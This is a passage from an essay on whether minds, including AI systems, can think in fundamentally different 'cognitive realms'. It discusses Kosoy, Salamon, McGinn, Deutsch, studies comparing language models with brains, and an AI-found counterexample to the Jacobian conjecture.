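It might not produce separate camps, though. At least for simple prediction tasks, the side-by-side method combines any two learnable syntaxes into a third that covers both. Without a universal syntax, minds could form an endless sequence, each able to think easily everything the earlier ones can, and more. That would be a difference of degree, so "realm" would be a misleading word for it.

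### Whether alignment needs more than one realm

Kosoy argues that people working on alignment can mostly ignore this multiplicity, if it exists. Her first premise is that a syntax equivalent to the human brain's is arguably enough for superintelligence. Her second is that any algorithm people can come up with plausibly has a syntax equivalent to or weaker than their own, because discovering a new syntax suggests a way to embed it in the one they already have.

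The first premise is easier to accept, but it only concerns what would be sufficient. Nobody knows what the brain's syntax is, so engineers can't deliberately keep to it. If stronger or just different syntaxes are within reach, a developer could build one without noticing. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the second premise.

That premise is convincing for algorithms that someone thinks up, since whoever invents decision trees must already be able to think about them. It is less convincing for systems found by automated search. In 2020 Google researchers used a program called AutoML-Zero to evolve learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations, starting with empty programs. The search found small neural networks trained by gradient descent, with refinements that the researchers identified by analysing the winning code. This case is consistent with Kosoy's premise, since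 people already had neural networks. But the researchers recognised the result after the search had found it, and nothing about the search guaranteed that they would.

Natural selection is a more serious counterexample to the reasoning behind the premise. It produced the brain's learning algorithm even though it couldn't hold any of the hypotheses that brains hold. Evidently, a search can find a syntax that has no counterpart in the searcher. People who run a blind search and keep whatever scores best are in much the same position as natural selection.

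Kosoy could answer that people, unlike evolution, can read the code of what they find. But people can write down a form of hypothesis without being able to think with it. Anyone can describe the decision tree with a billion leaves in one sentence, but nobody could use it in their head. People also wrote the architecture and training procedure of today's large neural networks, but still can't follow most of what the networks learn. Working through the calculations by hand would be the sort of inefficient translation that Kosoy's definition of universality excludes.

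Even on her view, the number of realms matters to theorists. A theory of agents has to assume some syntax, and the fewer realms there are, the more reason theorists have to expect a simple and natural choice. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a proposed alignment method, Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI learns its user's values and acts on them. An AI whose syntax made human concepts enormously hard to express would presumably be bad at this, even if it predicted everything else well.

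### Negotiation as another way of thinking

Benson-Tilsen's essay describes "non-epistemic thinking", in which a mind makes itself suitable for a task in a way that is hard to interpret as forming accurate beliefs. Another commenter suggested negotiation and persuasion as everyday examples. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Either driver can gain by giving up a normally useful ability, such as steering or sight. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, unless the other has already put on a blindfold and can't see it happen.

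The commenter also said that early humans who could quickly invent a believable excuse in front of an angry chief were more likely to survive, whether or not the excuse was true. The commenter argued that if people already have non-epistemic habits like this, researchers could study distant realms with the resources they have now.

Benson-Tilsen called this "(potentially) a great example". He agreed that groups of people can get very deeply into seeing one another in terms of conflict, and wondered whether arbitrarily capable agents could too.

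The steering wheel is a poor example of a different way of thinking. The trick works only if the driver correctly believes that the other driver can see it, and an ordinary Bayesian planner would do the same if it had the highest expected utility. Excuses are a more promising example. In Kosoy's terms, they change the semantics, because success now means convincing the listener. But a mind that also convinced itself would plan badly afterwards, so a mind able to redesign itself would have good reason to keep its excuses separate from its beliefs. The example may well describe people without extending to the capable agents Benson-Tilsen asks about.

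### Several models of how to be a mind

Anna Salamon (December 2024), a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, made a closely related proposal in *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Salamon uses "VNM-agent" to mean an entity that has a fixed utility function and maximises it for ever. She asks whether every mind becomes one as it gets smarter, or whether people happened to discover this piece of mathematics and took it as a role model.

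She guesses that there are several simple mathematical accounts of how to be a mind. Each would be stable under idealised assumptions, like the frictionless planes in physics problems, and would reinforce itself for a while in the real world. For example, someone who believes in being a VNM-agent would get better at being one.

She offers an economy as a possible example, because it gains power to shape the world without having a fixed utility function. It violates the axiom of independence, which requires that adding the same chance of some third outcome to two options doesn't change which is preferred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people have $100 each to spend on a town square, and one wants a fountain and the other a statue. The one who wants the fountain spends $50 protecting her house from a possible flood. If the flood never comes, she is outspent $100 to $50 and the statue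 wins, whereas with no risk of flood they would have been evenly matched. The risk of a flood has therefore changed the economy's preference between the fountain and the statue, even in the case where no flood happens.

Salamon admits that she has no mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from thieves or invading armies. She adds that she also lacks one for how a VNM-agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its processor, so the two examples may be equal in this respect.

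Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that agents who care only about the distant future will, other things equal, affect it more than agents who also have other concerns. This looks like pressure towards a single kind of mind. Salamon replied that such agents might create minds unlike themselves. A mind that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, because constantly supervising them would take a lot of resources.

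One commenter expected "a clean, elegant replacement" for the VNM picture, whereas Salamon expects a set of alternatives. The commenter argued that the universe generally has more hidden order than people can conceive of in advance, and that nobody before Darwin could have said what sort of theory would make sense of biology. Salamon answered that biology often has several fairly stable solutions, such as eyes, sonar and a sense of smell, which serve some of the same purposes.

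These two positions are compatible. Darwin's theory explains both why some animals have eyes and why others have sonar, and an elegant theory of minds could likewise predict several stable kinds. An elegant theory would count against realms only if it showed that all minds end up alike.

Convergence on VNM rationality wouldn't show that either. In the same thread, the commenter habryka complained that people imagine VNM rationality as a highly specific cognitive architecture, when the test is roughly whether anyone can exploit the agent through a series of bets. An agent that doesn't enjoy taxi rides but pays for one from New York to San Francisco and another straight back fails this test. Two minds could both pass and have almost nothing else in common. Salamon doubted that even this test is neutral, because applying the theorem to a real mind seems to her to assume that the mind keeps control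 of itself without having to give anything up, and that it can't gain allies by changing what it is.

Another comment in the thread is close to Kosoy's idea of syntax. It argues that every mind must start with assumptions it can't get from experience, such as its prior and how far it trusts its memory, and that only actual history can show which assumptions do well. Shared evidence usually reduces differences between priors over time, but the parity example suggests this may happen far too slowly to matter if one mind can hardly express what the other finds obvious.

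Benson-Tilsen made his February 2026 remarks about converging by choice in an exchange with the person who wrote *We are confused about agency*. The writer doubted there is any clean general answer to what determines a mind's effects, and compared the question to asking what determines the course of an embryo or an ecosystem. Benson-Tilsen said this was an open question and linked to his essay on realms. He granted that designing a safe mind might not require understanding all or even most minds. But he rejected the comparison because a mind can largely aim itself, while an embryo or an ecosystem is easily knocked off course.

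He also uses much the same test as Kosoy for what belongs to the core of a mind: "If something tends to get self-modified away, it's probably not core." She suspects that only one kind of agent passes this test, but several kinds could pass if minds choose some of their core elements.

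## Whether AI would think differently from people or only faster

If AI systems and people kept different core elements however much they improved, AI would differ from people in more than speed. One mind can differ from another in three ways. It may get to the same answers sooner. It may grasp things the other never could. Or it may be able to grasp the same things but use different concepts and methods, so that it finds some things easy that the other finds hard. Only this third kind of difference could exist between cognitive realms, because every realm is unbounded by definition.

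Benson-Tilsen does not estimate how far AI would exceed people. Anyone judging the size of that gap has to combine his question with other people's work on speed and reach.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superhuman intelligence could take. According to Katja Grace's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the things they can do. Bostrom compares this with the difference between people and other animals. A collective superintelligence is made of many smaller minds working together. Each form would be especially good at different tasks, but any of them could eventually build the others, so all three could do the same things indirectly.

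A mind could be qualitatively smarter than people, in Bostrom's sense, without being in another cognitive realm. It could think as people do but consider far more at once, like a chess player who sees ten moves ahead instead of three. A mind in another realm also wouldn't have to be superior, since it might be slow or have little memory.

Bostrom argues that AI could think much faster than people because electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons. A whole mind sped up by that factor would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds. Faster components don't guarantee this, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once, but the gap could be that large without any difference in the reach or kind of thinking.

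### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

The best-known argument that human understanding is limited is in the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain the things we explain with atoms, though it might notice that they needed explaining. Human minds can form ideas of things they haven't perceived, but they too have particular ways of forming concepts, and nothing guarantees that these are enough to solve every problem humans can recognise.

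McGinn thinks consciousness is such a problem. He holds that some natural property of the brain must account for it, but that introspection can't reveal this property because it shows people their experiences and not how those experiences depend on the brain. He also argues that people could not grasp a full theory of how a bat's brain produces its experience of echolocation. Such a theory would seem to tell us what that experience is like, and people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves. In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Erhan Demircioğlu objects that McGinn's reasons for closure conflict with his claim that a natural explanation exists.

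The physicist David Deutsch (2019) takes the opposite view in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argues that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other, and that all thinking is computation. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, subject only to limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. In an earlier book, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes, he says that claiming a realm is "explicable only to superhumans" would be no better than appealing to the supernatural.

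That charge doesn't work against McGinn, who says that what people can't understand need not be miraculous. A different mind might find it ordinary. Deutsch gives a better reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argues that if aliens had brains specially adapted to concepts that people lack, that hardware could only be another computer, which a universal computer could imitate.

McGinn's comparison with monkeys is also weaker than it looks, because people may have crossed a threshold that monkeys haven't. People have a detailed theory of the electron, though no one has ever seen one. McGinn notes that John Locke seems to have been wrong in thinking that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. This doesn't prove that people have no limits, since we could hardly list the ideas we are unable to have.

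If McGinn is right, human thought has a bound, so it isn't a cognitive realm. An AI without that bound might be in one, and people would be outside it. Deutsch rules out a difference in reach and, following Karl Popper, also holds that every thinking being must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by guessing explanations and criticising them. If that account is complete, there is only one realm, though two minds could still get their guesses from different sources. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a London Review of Books piece on McGinn, the philosopher Jerry Fodor suggests that not being smart enough and being "smart in the wrong way" may amount to the same thing. They do for a mind that is closed to a problem, since it fails either way, but an unbounded mind that was smart in a different way would still reach the answer, only by a different route and with a different amount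 of effort.

### Simulating a stronger mind

Benson-Tilsen remarks that any mind can simulate any other, or perhaps a weaker version of it. This is close to Deutsch's argument, and it is true in principle of any mind that a computer could run. But the pencil-and-paper problem is far worse for an AI that performs 10¹⁵ basic steps a second than for an ordinary processor. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the AI's thought. A day of its thought would take nearly three trillion years, roughly 200 times the age of the universe. Even if all eight billion people on Earth divided up the steps perfectly, which most computations wouldn't allow, they would need about 35 hours for each second of its thought.

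A computer could do the work instead, but then the person running it may understand very little of what it does. One commenter in the discussion of Deutsch compares this with trying to explain to his kindergarten self how group theory applies to semiconductors. The child could have learned each rule for manipulating the symbols, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked the rules out again if he forgot them. The commenter accepts that his future self might understand anything if extra hardware gradually became part of his own thinking. That seems right, but a person with enough additions might no longer think the way people do now, in which case they would have reached the AI's understanding by changing realm.

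A weaker version of a mind is easier to run but may leave out what mattered. A chess program that searches twenty moves ahead may sacrifice its queen for an advantage that appears at move twelve. The same program limited to three moves would find only the loss of the queen, so someone relying on it would play the wrong move despite having the right method.

People rarely have to repeat a computation to use its result. The successful sacrifice takes one line to write down, and a player can follow the winning variation without seeing the millions of positions the program rejected. So the 32 million years is how long it would take to reproduce an AI's thinking, which can be far longer than it takes to understand what the AI found.

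### How large the gap would be

If there is only one realm, AI and people would eventually differ only in speed, memory, number of copies and how much each has learned. Those differences could still be enormous. But AI and people would have much the same concepts once both understood a subject well, so a person with enough time and a good teacher could follow any particular piece of the AI's reasoning.

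If there are several realms and AI is in a different one from people, a single number can't describe the gap between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI performs steps 1,000 times as fast as a person. It needs a hundredth as many steps to solve a geometry problem, but fifty times as many to work out why a friend is upset. It would solve the geometry problem 100,000 times as fast as the person, but understand the friend only 20 times as fast. A person sped up 1,000 times would still be a hundred times slower than the AI at geometry, but fifty times faster at understanding the friend. A faster human mind would therefore be a poor model of the AI. The existence of realms would make AI's advantages more uneven, but would not by itself make AI more powerful.

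By Kosoy's argument, if people can design only algorithms whose syntax is equivalent to their own or weaker, AI would exceed people mainly in speed, memory and data, though its semantics might still differ. But if an automated search found a syntax that people can't efficiently translate into their own, the gap between AI and people could be very large on some problems and absent on others. Making up for the weaker syntax with speed would then take a very large amount of computation, as it would for the decision-tree learner in the parity example.

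### Safety and interpretation

According to Benson-Tilsen, if realms exist, minds in some of them might be safer, or easier to align or interpret, than minds in others. He adds that success in interpreting a mind might depend on the interpreter's own realm. He doesn't say which realms would be safer, and nothing in the definition suggests that an unfamiliar way of thinking would be more dangerous.

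Methods that work on one kind of mind may fail on another. Suppose researchers find an internal signal that appears whenever a model states something it represents as false. The method works only if the model has something like beliefs, which can agree or disagree with what it says. Evolution seems to have no beliefs, and some minds might not either. In such a mind, the signal might not appear because there are no beliefs to contradict, and the researchers might mistake its absence for honesty.

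Using one AI to interpret another would help if both were in the same cognitive realm. But people would then have the same difficulty interpreting the first AI, unless it could also translate what it understood into terms they could follow.

AI researchers already have a related disagreement. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes "realists", who think intelligence is one universal capacity, from "pluralists", who think it consists of many capacities tied to particular settings. Realists tend to look for alignment methods that would work everywhere, and pluralists for methods suited to each context. But pluralism doesn't establish that there are cognitive realms. One of the paper's examples for pluralism is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction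 it has travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would be disastrous in a forest. The ant's way of navigating is different but bounded, so a pluralist could be right about ants and people even if every unbounded mind thought in the same way.

### Language models and brains

Large language models are the obvious place to look for evidence. They learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. In *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023), Max H argues that this doesn't mean they have learned to think like people, because a system can predict a process well without working in a similar way. For example, a programmer can predict what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine instructions and executing them one by one, as the computer does.

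Max H then imagines aliens training a model of the same design on their own internet. It might think like the aliens, or it might think like the models that people have trained on human text. If it were more like the human-trained models, the design and the task would have shaped its thinking more than who wrote the text. Max H also allows that humans, aliens and both kinds of model might all think alike in some important way, and then there would be no separate realms. Nobody can run the experiment, but it points to two influences that studies of existing models usually can't separate, because human text is nearly all there is to train on.

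One commenter thought that models resembled people making snap judgements, and suggested testing this by training a person and a model on the same unfamiliar stream of data to see whether they made the same mistakes. Max H doubted that comparing mistakes could settle the question without examining the mechanisms that produced them.

Another commenter replied with more than a dozen studies comparing language models with recordings of brain activity. Many of them found that a model's internal states help predict how a brain responds to the same words. The verdict in the thread was that the models are "somewhat alien, not highly alien". Max H answered that the studies mainly show a resemblance to the parts of the brain that process language, which is a narrower claim than a resemblance to human thought as a whole. His own argument is also narrow, since it concerns the prediction of the next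 word or so and sets aside the long chains of written reasoning that models now use for much of their hardest work.

Later work has extended the comparison to concepts. Changde Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 everyday objects, they built a map with 66 dimensions that places objects close together if the models treated them as alike. The map grouped objects much as people do, and many of its dimensions were easy to interpret. It also matched patterns of activity in several brain regions, including one that responds strongly to faces. The match was inexact but much closer than one would expect if the models divided up the world in an alien way.

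This is evidence that well-understood structure looks the same to different minds, but it has two weaknesses as evidence against realms. First, the models learned about the objects from human descriptions and pictures, so they may have copied the human grouping instead of arriving at it independently. Second, minds can share concepts and still think differently. A traveller with a road map and another who has memorised the driving time between every pair of towns will agree about which towns are close together. But if a bridge closes, the first can look for another road, while the second can't tell which of the memorised times are now wrong. The odd-one-out test doesn't measure how a mind uses its concepts or makes new ones, both of which are part of a realm.

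### An AI result that people came to understand

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because people can study what an AI found even if they can't follow how it thought. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The problem, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, and that another polynomial map can undo it.

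Fable's map works on lists of three numbers. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can work with fractions can check this in a few minutes, but finding the map was harder. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that a general map of this degree has 360 adjustable numbers and would have to satisfy 1,329 equations. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to succeed.

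Two days later the mathematician Terence Tao explained the example on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different inputs give the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. But if the cubic changes only slightly, its roots move only slightly, and one can still tell which of them came from the linear factor. The map therefore gives neighbouring inputs different outputs even though some distant inputs share one, which is what a counterexample needs. Tao then cut the number of dimensions to three. For one kind of cut, the remaining inputs form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. By August, *Divisors in projective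 bundles over the projective line* (2026) had given an explanation that doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates.

In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, suggests a good test of understanding. You understand something when it fits in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. By that test, people understood the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within days or weeks. It was clearly within human reach, and although an AI discovered it, it was not hard to explain in familiar terms. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Shuhong Gao, 2026) even extended the idea to every higher dimension.

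But these explanations are little evidence of how Fable thought. Arno van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, except that he had used AI. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and wanted to see how someone could have found the example without AI. He made the simplest choice he could at each step, and arrived at essentially the same map. But he started from the form of Fable's third polynomial, so the known answer guided his search. He showed that there is a route to the answer that a person could follow, but Fable may have taken that route, Tao's, or one that nobody has thought of.

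People didn't produce the explanations alone either. Andy Jiang used AI to find the first geometric account, which appeared the day after the announcement. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot, and Gao used Fable to help with proofs and writing. This fits Deutsch's view that people extend their thinking with whatever tools they have, but it makes the case a poor test of what people could understand unaided.

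It is also a favourable case for human understanding, because a person posed the problem in human notation, the model had learned mathematics from people, and the answer fits on a few lines. A mind with a different history might choose problems that people wouldn't think of, and define its solutions using concepts that take years to learn. People's failure to understand such a result wouldn't show that the mind was in another realm, because the result might just be very long. Stronger evidence would be a short result that people could check but still couldn't explain after years of trying, while minds of the AI's own kind found it obvious.
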